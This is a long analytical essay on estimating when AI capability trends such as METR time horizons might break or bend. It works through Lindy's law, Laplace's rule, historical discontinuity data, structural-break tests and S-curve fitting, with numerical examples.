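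Ten years without a break is only modest evidence that breaks are rare. The chance of ten such years is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, if the risk of a break is 1% a year, and 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, if the risk is 10% a year. The evidence therefore favours the lower risk by about 2.6 to 1.

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely at the start should now give the lower one a 72% probability. The chance of a break in the coming year is then 0.72 × 1% + 0.28 × 10%, or about 3.5%, down from 5.5% before the ten years without a break.

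Each year without a break multiplies the odds of a 1% yearly risk over a 10% yearly risk by 0.99/0.9, or 1.1. It takes about 48 such years to shift the odds by a factor of 100. Smaller risks are even harder to tell apart. Ten years without a break shift the odds toward a 0.1% yearly risk over a 1% risk by a factor of only 1.09, which is almost no evidence.

More data points within the same ten years don't help either. Counting the decade as 120 months turns a 10% yearly risk into a monthly risk of less than 1%, so the ratio for the whole decade is still 2.6 to 1. Many models close to a trend line can allow a precise estimate of its slope but provide little evidence about how long the trend will last.

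### Estimating the chance from age alone

A forecaster who has no idea what the yearly risk of a trend breaking is can still estimate it from the trend's age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Copernicus denied that the Earth has a special place in the universe. Gott applied the idea to time by assuming that, unless there is a reason to think otherwise, we are observing something at an ordinary moment in its life.

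Suppose a trend has lasted T years, and let X be the fraction of its total life that has already passed. If the moment of observation is random, X is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The total life is T/X. The trend ends within t more years if T/X is less than T + t, which means that X is greater than T/(T + t). The chance of that is

P(ends within t) = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

By this reasoning, the trend has a 50% chance of continuing for at least as long as it has already lasted, and a 95% chance of continuing for between 1/39 and 39 times that long.

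Gott first used the idea at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. He told a friend that there was a 50% chance it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), a critique by the physicist Carlton Caves, quotes Gott's account.

Alexander uses the same formula, which he calls Lindy's law, in his Astral Codex Ten essay on sigmoids. He imagines walking past a geyser with a sign giving the time since its last eruption. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, the formula gives a chance of 60/70, or 86%, that another will occur in the next hour. If it was 100,000 years ago, the chance is around one in a billion. He then dates the era of AI scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. The formula gives a chance of 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, that the trend ends within two years.

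Lindy's law has two versions, which give different probabilities of a break. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the median and mean remaining life cannot both equal the age so far. If the median equals the age, the chance of surviving from age T to age T + t is T/(T + t), as in Gott's formula, and the mean is infinite. If the mean equals the age, the chance of surviving is the square of that fraction, so a seven-year-old trend has a 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, chance of breaking within two years. Alexander describes the law both as a median and as how long a process continues "on average", but his 22% comes from the median version, 1 − 7/9.

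### Laplace's rule and a constant yearly risk

Pierre-Simon Laplace reached almost the same estimate two centuries ago without assuming anything about the moment of observation. He considered an urn with an unknown proportion of black and white balls, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. If every proportion was equally likely at the start and the first n balls are all white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). If each quiet year counts as a white ball, the chance of a break in the eighth year after seven quiet ones is 1/9.

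After n years without a break, Laplace's rule gives a probability of m/(n + m + 1) that the pattern will break in the next m years. For seven years without a break and a two-year window, that is 2/10, or 20%. Counting the same periods in months (84 and 24) gives 24/109, or 22.0%. As the counting intervals get shorter, Laplace's answer approaches Gott's.

Both estimates fall as a trend gets older, but the trend itself doesn't necessarily become sturdier. Ord illustrates this with a radioactive atom. If we know its decay rate, its age is irrelevant, because an atom that has lasted a year is exactly as likely to decay tomorrow as a new one. If we don't know the rate, each day it survives is evidence against high rates, so its expected remaining life grows even though the atom hasn't changed.

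If a trend has a known 10% risk of breaking each year, the chance of a break within the next two years is 19%, whether the trend is seven years old or seventy. If the risk is unknown, the answer depends on which risks seemed possible at the start. Laplace's rule starts by treating a 90% yearly risk as just as plausible as a 10% one, which is a strange assumption for a measure of technological progress. As a result, it gives a 50% chance of a break in the first year, before any evidence comes in.

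Ord's mathematics makes it possible to try a less extreme one. If the yearly rate of breaks is equally likely to be anything from zero to K, the chance of lasting t years is

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

With K at 0.1, the chance that a seven-year-old trend breaks within two years is 1 − S(9)/S(7), or about 8%. All of the following estimates start from the same seven quiet years:

| Assumption | Chance of a break within two years |
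|---|---|
| Known risk of 1% a year | 2% |
| Unknown constant rate, from 0 to 0.1 a year | 8% |
| Known risk of 10% a year | 19% |
| Laplace's rule, counted in years | 20% |
| Gott's formula | 22% |
| Unknown rate that rises in proportion to the trend's age | 40% |

The last row matters for any trend that gets harder to sustain. Ord shows that the remaining life of such a trend still tends to lengthen with age, but more slowly. The effect disappears if the risk of the trend ending rises exponentially, as the risk of death does for elderly people, or if the forecaster is certain that the risk cannot fall below some minimum.

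### When there is a known time scale

Gott tested his formula on the 44 plays and musicals that were running in New York on the day he published it. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports that 40 had closed, all within the 95% limits. For the 313 world leaders in power that day, the formula was right about 295 and wrong about 17, a success rate of 94.55%, with one case undecided.

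These results are less impressive than they look, because the upper limit is 1,521 times the lower one. For a play that has run for a week, the formula predicts from about four more hours to nine more months. The tests also cover everything that was running or in power on a certain day, regardless of its age. About 95% of such cases must be in the middle 95% of their lives, so the formula succeeds almost by definition.

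Caves (2008) argues in *Predicting future duration from present age*, a new version of his critique, that the formula loses this guarantee once the forecaster knows the age of the particular thing. The correct calculation starts with a prior probability for each possible lifespan, discards the lifespans shorter than the thing's current age, and rescales the remaining probabilities. If Π(T) is the prior chance of lasting at least T years, the chance that a thing T years old lasts t more years is Π(T + t)/Π(T). This equals Gott's answer only if Π(T) is proportional to 1/T, which means the forecaster has no idea whether the natural time scale is days or centuries.

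Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Gott's formula gave each dog a 50% chance of living to twice its current age. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that it would die before reaching twice its current age. If Gott had believed the 50% figure, he would have expected to win $3,000 in total. He refused, and by 2008 all six dogs were dead. Gott replies that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that the formula should do well for the group as a whole. But someone asking about a particular AI trend already knows its age, like someone asking about a particular dog.

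Gott's estimate of how long Bill Clinton would remain president shows how much a known time scale helps. When Clinton had been in office for 127 days, the formula gave a 95% range of 3 to 4,953 more days. Gott used the constitution, election results and the fates of earlier presidents to narrow the range to between 226 and 2,796 more days, and Clinton served another 2,795.

Alexander's geyser example has the same weakness. Someone who knows that a geyser erupts about every 90 minutes and last erupted 80 minutes ago should expect another eruption soon, but the formula gives only a 20% chance of one in the next 20 minutes. Caves thinks the formula gives the best estimate only when no time scale is known. Anyone who knows when a trend will run out of money, data or electricity has a time scale and should use that instead.

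### How often technologies have jumped

A forecaster can look at what happened to other trends rather than at the age of one. Russell's chicken lacked this information. The research group AI Impacts spent several years looking for sudden leaps in past technologies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives.

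The group measured the size of a discontinuity in years. For each new record, they worked out how long the previous trend would have taken to make the same progress, then subtracted the time that had actually passed. They called a discontinuity large if it came to at least a hundred years, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

Grace counts ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities. One was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Another was the 1987 discovery of a ceramic that superconducts, or loses all electrical resistance, at over 90 degrees above absolute zero. The previous record was around 30 degrees.

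At least one such leap occurred in 32% of the trends. Leaps occurred at an average rate of only about 0.1% per trend per year, but they accounted for 14% of all the progress. Sharp changes in the rate of growth were more common. They occurred in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity, though Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check. These changes are more relevant than leaps to anyone extrapolating a rate. For example, the brightest artificial light improved by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year for the next 65 years.

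The way AI Impacts chose its cases probably makes discontinuities look more common than they are. AI Impacts (2019) explains that the researchers deliberately looked for technologies that had seen discontinuities, and gathered about ninety suggestions of possible ones, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and offering a bounty. Grace therefore treats the 32% as at best an upper limit for an ordinary trend.

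The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid that bias in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big and guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which makes 4 in 50, rounded to 10%. He multiplied this by a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that ever jump, and got 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, and took the one-third from AI Impacts' results. For AI, he raised the chance of ever jumping to 30% and the yearly chance if it does to 2%, but admitted that he had no principled way of choosing these figures.

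A yearly chance of 0.1% is about a hundredth of the 11% that Laplace's rule gives after seven years without a break. Most of the gap comes from the definition of a break. The smallest leap that AI Impacts calls substantial is ten years of progress at once, which would multiply the time horizon about 140,000 times at METR's long-run doubling time of seven months. A model three years ahead of the trend would have a horizon 35 times longer than expected and still count as continuous progress. AI Impacts found no substantial discontinuity in either of its two AI trends, chess and image recognition, but this rules out only enormous leaps.

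The size of a leap also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that the size of British warships had been following.

These counts leave out slowdowns because the researchers were looking for unusually fast progress. For example, nobody built anything taller than the Egyptian pyramids for nearly four thousand years, but that slowdown isn't included in the 0.1%.

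### When to start the clock

Gott's formula needs a start date, and AI offers several:

| The trend starts with | Age in 2026 | Chance of a break within two years |
|---|---|---|
| The founding of the field in 1956 | 70 years | 3% |
| The deep learning breakthrough of 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| The era of scaling from 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| The faster growth since 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

Alexander admits that the choice of 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. He also writes that time should be counted from when the trend last changed shape. If METR's time horizons began to double faster in 2024, his rule gives the 50% chance in the last row.

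Starting again in 2024 ignores the five earlier years, though, which contain some information about how often breaks happen. Laplace's rule can include them by putting the chance of a break in the next year, after k breaks in n years, at (k + 1)/(n + 2). With one break in seven years, that is 2/9, or 22%, and the chance over two years is 38%. This is a more sensible estimate than 50% for someone who accepts that there was a break in 2024.

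The rows of the table also describe different trends, and a trend's age should be counted from when the specific claim began to hold. "AI keeps getting better" has been true for decades and will probably stay true for a few more years, but it predicts almost nothing. The claim that time horizons double every three or four months is much more informative, but it has been true for only a short time. A forecaster who quotes that fast recent rate, but takes the low risk of a break from a trend that began in 2019, is combining two different claims.

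### Trends that people notice because they are old

Gott's derivation assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment, but people rarely notice a trend at a random moment. He says he wouldn't use the formula at a wedding, because guests come to see the beginning of a marriage. Trends have the opposite problem, because they become famous only after they have lasted for years.

If people notice a trend only after five years, someone who sees it in its seventh year is two years into the period when it could have been noticed. Gott's argument then applies to those two years, so the chance of a break in the next two is 50% instead of 22%. Caves's approach doesn't have this problem, since it starts from a prior about lifespans and doesn't depend on how the observer came to look, but the forecaster has to choose that prior.

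Luck can mislead the forecaster as well. If a thousand trends each had a 10% risk of breaking every year, about 42 would be left after thirty years, and people would write about those. Someone who applied Gott's formula to a survivor would get a 6% chance of a break within two years, but the true chance would still be 19%. If some of the thousand were sturdier than others from the start, the survivors would mostly be the sturdy ones, and their age would be evidence that they will last. A forecaster can't tell which case applies from a single trend's record, and needs data on many similar trends, including forgotten ones that ended early.

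### Slowdown or speed-up

Alexander uses the 22% in an argument with people who expect AI progress to stall, but the formula gives the chance of any change in the trend, including a speed-up. Someone who thinks a speed-up is as likely as a slowdown should put the chance of a slowdown within two years at 11%.

The forecast depends heavily on whether a break slows progress or speeds it up. A five-hour time horizon that doubles every seven months reaches 54 hours after two years. If growth stops after the first year, the horizon stays at 16 hours. If the doubling time instead falls to 3.6 months after the first year, the horizon reaches 165 hours by the end of the second.

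## Testing whether a trend has already changed

A forecast that a trend will probably last two more years is not useful if the trend ended six months ago. The first data points after a break look much like noise, so people often keep extending the old trend without knowing it has ended. Statisticians look for a past break by comparing how well one line fits all the data with how well two lines fit the data before and after the possible break. Two lines never fit worse than one, even when nothing has changed, so the test is whether they fit better by more than chance would explain.

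### A break at a known date

The series below is invented. It grows by 2 a month up to month 5 and by 5 a month afterwards, with noise added to each value.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 11 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 17 | 22 | 30 | 33 | 36 | 44 |

Suppose a forecaster has some outside reason to suspect a change after month 5, such as a new factory opening. The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for this situation in 1960. The forecaster fits one line to all ten months, squares the gap between the line and each value, and adds up the squares, which gives 66.4. Separate lines for months 1 to 5 and months 6 to 10 leave only 10 each. The test statistic is

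F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

where S is the total for the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the totals for the separate lines, n is the number of data points and k is the number of coefficients in each line. A straight line has two, its level and its slope. So F is (46.4/2) / (20/6), or 6.95. If nothing had changed, F would exceed 5.14 in 5% of such series and 6.95 in only 2.7%, so the forecaster has fairly good evidence of a break.

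A one-off jump followed by growth at the old rate can produce the same large F as a lasting change of slope, although the two lead to very different forecasts.

The test also assumes that the errors are independent, but the errors in METR's time horizons aren't, because every model attempts the same tasks. If a few of the long tasks are easier than their human completion times imply, they lengthen the horizons of all the strongest models together, and the test can show a break when the trend hasn't changed.

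### Searching for the date

Usually nobody knows the date in advance. Someone looks at a chart, sees a bend and tests for a break there. In the invented series, the forecaster could have tried any of these dates:

| Break after month | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3.25 | 8.08 | 6.95 | 7.26 | 1.99 |

Three of the five dates pass the 5.14 threshold, and a break after month 4 has the highest F, at 8.08. If the forecaster had chosen that date beforehand, an F that high would occur by chance only 2% of the time. For someone who tries five dates and keeps the best, the probability could be as high as 10%, because each date is another chance to get a high F by luck.

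The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out the proper correction in 1993. When two coefficients may change and the search covers the middle 70% of a long series, the 5% threshold for the largest F is about 5.9, roughly double the 3.0 that applies to a date fixed beforehand. (Andrews's thresholds are for series without a time trend. Timothy Vogelsang later calculated others for series that have one.)

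The search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data because a line fitted to a handful of points is too unreliable to compare. For a record that runs from 2019 to 2026, this excludes about the last year, which is the period forecasters most want to know about.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method in 1998 to series that may have several breaks. For a given number of breaks, their procedure finds the dates that minimize the total of squared gaps. It can also add breaks one at a time, with a higher threshold for each, because every new segment is another place where a break could appear by chance. They also derived margins of error for the dates, which can be wide. Even in the invented series, a break after month 6 fits nearly as well as one after month 4.

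### Watching for a break as readings arrive

A forecaster who updates a prediction every month needs a test that can run continuously. The best known is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which Brown, Durbin and Evans adapted to regression lines in 1975. Each month, the forecaster fits a line to all the earlier data, predicts the next value and records the error. While the trend holds, the errors are positive as often as negative, so their sum stays near zero. After the trend changes, the errors tend to have the same sign, and the sum drifts away from zero.

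In the invented series, the forecasts for months 6 to 10 are all too low, by 2.0, 6.7, 3.6, 1.8 and 5.7. By month 10 the sum, in units of the typical miss, is 6.0. This is below the 5% limit of 8.0, so CUSUM doesn't detect a change, even though the growth rate has more than doubled. CUSUM is less sensitive than Chow's test because it isn't given the date of the suspected change.

Waiting for a single surprising value is also slow. A line fitted to the first five months predicts 22 for month 7, with a 95% range of about 10 either way, so the actual value of 30 falls inside the range. The first value outside the range comes in month 10.

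Any test that is repeated as new data arrive has to trade false alarms against delay in detecting a real change. E. S. Page invented one such test, CUSUM, in 1954 for quality control in factories. In tables for the usual version, with the alarm threshold set at 4 units, a stable process triggers a false alarm about once in 168 readings, and a shift of one standard deviation goes undetected for about 8 readings. Raising the threshold to 5 units cuts false alarms to about one in 465 readings but lengthens the delay to about 10.

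A factory can take 10 readings in an hour, but AI time horizons yield only about four record-setting readings a year. METR's January 2026 update included 11 record-setting models, released over less than three years. At that pace, eight readings take two years. A change in the growth rate would show up somewhat sooner than a fixed shift, because each reading would be further from the old trend line than the one before. A test that gives a false alarm once in 168 readings would give one about every 40 years, so an AI forecaster could sensibly choose a much more sensitive test than a factory would.

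### Forecasting after a suspected break

The forecaster still needs a number while the tests remain inconclusive. Suppose it is month 7 of the invented series, and two values have come in since the break. The obvious methods give very different forecasts for month 10, when the actual value will be 44:

| Method used in month 7 | Forecast for month 10 |
|---|---|
| Line through all seven months | 35.4 |
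| The same, with weights that halve every two months | 38.4 |
| Line through the last four months | 40.2 |
| Line through the last two months | 54.0 |
| Average of the six lines through the last two to seven months | 42.4 |

The longest window gives a forecast that is too low because it is mostly old data, and the shortest gives one that is even further off because it contains only two noisy values. In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2007), Pesaran and Timmermann showed that the best window often begins before the break, even when the forecaster knows exactly when the break happened. Data from before the break bias the forecast but also make it less erratic, and the second effect can be larger when the break is small or recent.

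When the date and size of the break are uncertain, averaging the forecasts from many windows is a reasonable hedge because the result doesn't depend on one guess about when the new trend began. The average came closest in the table, though partly by luck.

Michael Clements and David Hendry studied why economic forecasts fail and put most of the blame on sudden shifts in level. One remedy they studied is to add the latest forecast error to later forecasts. In the example, the line through months 1 to 5 predicted 22 for month 7, which was 8 too low. Adding 8 to its later predictions gives 32 for month 8, close to the actual value of 33, but only 36 for month 10. This corrects the level immediately but not the slope. It also carries any noise in the latest value into every later forecast.

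Reacting to noise can produce larger forecast errors than missing a real change in the trend. Suppose each time-horizon reading typically misses the true trend by half a doubling, a factor of 1.4, and a new reading arrives every three months. (METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 170 to 729 minutes, is roughly consistent with an error of that size.) Someone who estimates the growth rate from the last two readings will typically be wrong by a factor of seven a year ahead, while someone who uses the last eight will be wrong by a factor of about 1.2. If the doubling time really has fallen from seven months to four, a forecaster who ignores the change will be too low by a factor of 2.4 after a year, which is still a much smaller error than the typical one from using two readings.

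### The history of measured doubling times

Estimates of how fast time horizons are doubling have shortened a great deal since the first one:

| Published | Tasks | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, Kwa and colleagues | Original set | Since 2019 | about 7 months |
| August 2025, Greenblatt | Original set | Long run | about 210 days |
| | | 2024 only | about 185 days |
| | | 2025 only | about 135 days |
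| January 2026, METR | Original set | Since 2023 | 165 days |
| | | Since 2024 | 109 days |
| January 2026, METR | Enlarged set | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| | | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues | New, longer tasks | Public models | 3.6 months, or 110 days |

Greenblatt's figures and the latest one, 210, 185, 135 and 110 days, come from different time windows and different tasks, so each drop needs its own explanation. They look like a smooth acceleration only without the rest of the table. METR's January figure for models since 2024 was 89 days, which is faster than the November figure of 110. The November figure is also almost identical to the 109 days that the original tasks gave for the same starting year.

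The difference between 210 days and 185 is too small to show that the trend has changed. METR's 95% interval for the whole period since 2019, on the original tasks, is 162 to 223 days, which includes both. An estimate based on one year of data is far less certain than one based on six. METR suggested in July 2025 that horizons might have doubled every four months in 2024, much faster than Greenblatt's estimate for the same year.

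There is also reason to expect that horizons would grow quickly around that time even if ability improved no faster than before. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour the following February. Much of that tenfold rise was below 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely increases with task length. This can't explain the growth since then, because the record has stayed above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length.

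The change in doubling time from 185 to 135 days is larger, but it depends on a few models. If five readings spread over a year each scatter around the trend by half a doubling, a measured doubling time of 135 days has a 95% range of about 93 to 250 days. That range includes the old rate, so the apparent change could be chance. If the scatter is half as large, the range is 110 to 175 days, which excludes the old rate. The true scatter is probably smaller than METR's intervals for single models suggest, because errors in the tasks tend to shift the estimates for neighbouring models in the same direction, but five points are too few to measure it well.

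Greenblatt's compromise forecast of 170 days resembles an average across windows. He had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, could plausibly bring 8-hour horizons by August 2025. So although progress was faster than its historical average, he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%.

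If a single jump at o3 had caused the faster pace of 2025, growth would have returned to one doubling about every 210 days, and horizons a year later would have been about half as long as the 135-day rate implied. METR's later estimates count against this explanation, because growth in the models released since August 2025 has been at least as fast as the 135-day rate. No test on the 2025 data could have settled the question. That required data from later models, for which the two explanations predicted different horizons.

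The drop in doubling time from about 4.4 months (135 days) to 3.6 months could be entirely due to noise or to the new tasks. After a full year, the two rates lead to time horizons that differ by a factor of only 1.5, while METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 alone spans a factor of more than four.

### When the tasks change

The January revision shows how much the tasks can affect the measured rate, even when the models are the same. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were released 986 days apart. On the original tasks, their horizons were 5.4 and 289 minutes, which gives one doubling every 172 days. On the enlarged set, they were 3.5 and 320 minutes, which gives a faster rate of one doubling every 151 days.

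The November suite is a bigger change. Newsroom America describes its new tasks as far longer and more open-ended than the originals. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers. A year earlier, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the older set. Comparing the two figures directly is misleading because a set with harder tasks at a given length would give every model a shorter horizon. The comparison implies a doubling time of about five months, which looks like a slowdown against the trend estimate of 3.6 months.

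Corrections to the calculations have mattered less. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in how it kept its fitted curves from becoming too extreme. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. It lengthens the doubling time from 89 days to about 92 when spread over two years of growth at the January rate. But modelling choices like this affect the estimates more as models complete nearly all the tasks in the older set.

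The evidence for some acceleration since the early years is stronger than the evidence for any one step. On METR's enlarged set, the interval for the doubling time of models since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, entirely below the 196 days for the whole period. A single line through the whole period also fits slightly worse than it did before the update, as it would if the true trend had bent. *METR time horizons*, a post about the January figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling time of 110 days) and growth before 2024 at about threefold (230 days).

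This comparison is weakest for the period before 2023. METR couldn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the enlarged set, so it reused their original measurements for the long-run trend. Those three models are its only record-setters from before 2023. A formal break test would fit a line to those three points, leaving only one degree of freedom to estimate how noisy the old trend was. METR's data therefore support the claim that horizons have grown faster since 2023 than before, but they leave the earlier rate, and so the size of the change, quite uncertain.

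### Errors in the human times

Every reading also depends on how long the tasks take people, which METR treats as exactly known. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, errors in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling times by less than 10%. Taking failed human attempts into account, which METR doesn't do, made the horizons 28% to 47% longer. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' margins of error by 14%.

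The doubling time is much less sensitive to errors in the human times because it depends on ratios between horizons. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, so the trend line on a logarithmic scale shifts but keeps its slope. A forecaster can then be badly wrong about what a model can do today and still be right about how fast the record is rising.

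An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the times for those tasks too short compared with those for the easier tasks. He couldn't test this with the published data and has asked METR for the data to check it. If this error halved the measured horizon of Opus 4.5 and left GPT-4's unchanged, correcting it would shorten the doubling time between the two models from 151 days to 131, which is as large as the effect of changing the task set. Until someone checks, the rate has been shown to be robust only to the errors he could vary.

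### One line or two on the capabilities index

Time horizons come from one organisation's tasks, so a break that also appears in other measures is more convincing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible curves on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics tests, and one based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

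Epoch judged the curves by how well they forecast later results. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. This test is stricter than comparing how well the curves fit past data, which favors more flexible curves. To prevent a burst of releases from looking like faster progress, Epoch also reran the analysis on daily values filled in between records, and its main conclusions stayed the same.

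Epoch drew one line through reasoning models, which generate a long chain of working before they answer, and another through all other models. These two lines fit the data better than a single line on the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The trend therefore both jumped and changed slope, which Chow's test can't distinguish.

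The split is by type of model, so it has no single break date, and both trends continue side by side for a while. Epoch places the change around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Several things changed within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer, so the label "reasoning" covers several causes.

Epoch also used a statistical criterion called BIC to choose between a straight line and a line with one bend at the best-fitting date. BIC penalizes each extra coefficient, so a bend is chosen only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. That version did not perform best on these three measures, and several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures. Epoch therefore finds strong evidence of acceleration but can't determine a precise growth rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between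 trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion about METR's January data, which four quite different models fit about equally well.

Epoch's winning split, which gives reasoning models a separate trend line, relies partly on hindsight. Epoch chose it after the acceleration was already visible, and a forecaster in early 2024 could not have used it because there were no reasoning models yet. Choosing a grouping this way is a milder form of searching for the best break date. But the developers' change of method is documented independently of the scores, so the split deserves more trust than a date picked from a chart.

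WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch suggests developers haven't trained them for. Epoch also warns that the record includes only about a year from before reasoning models, which may be too short to reveal a break. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. The faster rate may therefore not apply to other kinds of work.

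### How soon a speed-up would show

An index built from dozens of benchmarks should reveal a new acceleration sooner than a single test, which quickly becomes too easy. Ho and colleagues found that their index could detect a rapid acceleration of the kind that might follow if AI automated its own development. How soon it could do so depends on the size of the change compared with the ordinary gaps between models.

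The estimated normal growth rate is 0.55 points a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If that rate suddenly doubled, the best model would be about 0.14 points above the old trend after three months. This equals the gap between o3 and GPT-5, so one unusually good release could produce it without any lasting change. The lead over the old trend would be about 0.28 points after six months, more than the 0.2-point spread among the ten best models when the paper came out, and 0.55 points after a year. A doubling should therefore become fairly clear within six months to a year, if developers keep releasing models and someone tests them promptly.

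A 20% speed-up would be harder to detect. It would raise growth to 0.66 points a year, which is still inside the interval for the old rate, and after a year the best model would be only 0.11 points above the trend. It could take several years to distinguish this from an ordinary run of good models. By then the effect on time horizons would be large, because each 0.11 points makes the horizon 1.5 times as long under Ho and colleagues' conversion.

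The newest results are also the least reliable. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of recent benchmarks, because few models have done well on them so far. As more models succeed, the estimated difficulties may fall, and the scores of the latest models may shift too. An apparent break in the last few months of the index could therefore shrink or disappear without any new information about those models.

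The same conversion allows a rough check on the doubling times. Growth of 0.55 points a year corresponds to a time horizon that doubles every 4.1 months, and the interval of 0.45 to 0.67 corresponds to between 3.4 and 5.0 months. Greenblatt's 135 days (about 4.4 months) and METR's latest 3.6 months both fall within that range, while the old doubling time of seven months is well outside it. The check is only partly independent because Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to METR's time horizons.

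Researchers with access to a company's internal data may spot a change earlier. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on one of the company's own measures (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). The cause remains uncertain.

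## Choosing between an exponential, an S-curve and faster growth

METR's measurements show that time horizons have grown faster since 2023 than before, but not which curve the growth follows. An exponential, an S-curve with a distant ceiling and a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking can all closely fit the same few points. Their forecasts for two years later can differ by a factor of several hundred.

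### How alike the curves are at first

Let e be the value that an exponential has reached, and let K be the ceiling of an S-curve that starts out along the same path. The S-curve's value is then

S = e / (1 + e/K)

While e is much smaller than K, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, so S is almost equal to e. As e becomes very large, S approaches K. With a ceiling of 100 hours, the two curves compare as follows:

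| Exponential | S-curve | S-curve is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.99 hours | 1% |
| 10 hours | 9.1 hours | 9% |
| 25 hours | 20 hours | 20% |
| 50 hours | 33 hours | 33% |
| 100 hours | 50 hours | 50% |
| 400 hours | 80 hours | 80% |

When the exponential reaches a tenth of the S-curve's ceiling, the S-curve is only 9% lower. After the exponential doubles about 3.3 more times, the S-curve is half as high as the exponential. That takes 23 months if time horizons double every seven months, and 12 months if they double every 3.6 months. The S-curve is then at its turning point, where it gains the most hours per month.

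A gap of 9% is far too small to see in METR's data. Suppose, as before, that each reading typically misses the trend by half a doubling. The 9% gap is about a seventh of a doubling, so a forecaster would need around 50 readings at that level to detect it with reasonable confidence, and record-setting models arrive only about four times a year. At the turning point the gap is a whole doubling, and a single reading could be enough to detect it. A forecaster therefore tends to get clear evidence of a ceiling only around the turning point. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the forecaster knows the exponential exactly and doesn't have to estimate it from the same readings.

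Estimating the height of the ceiling is harder still. Suppose the exponential would have reached 8 hours by now. If the latest model's measured horizon is 7.5 hours, the formula gives a ceiling of 120 hours. At 7 hours the ceiling is 56 hours, and at 6 it is 24. A measurement of 8 hours or more gives no ceiling. The difference between 6 and 7.5 hours is well within the usual measurement error, yet it changes the ceiling by a factor of five. METR gives this instability as a reason for not fitting an S-curve to its time horizons, and adds that it has seen no sign of their growth slowing.

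Epidemics are easier to forecast than AI progress because forecasters can estimate the ceiling without relying on the curve itself. As Alexander notes in an Astral Codex Ten essay, they can work out an epidemic's course from how fast the disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people can catch it. Nobody has a comparable number for the longest task an AI model could ever do.

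### An S-curve fitted to METR's readings

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* that the turning point had already passed. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models and got a turning point of 6 June 2025. They were responding to METR's claim that S-curves fitted to its data have turning points only in the distant future.

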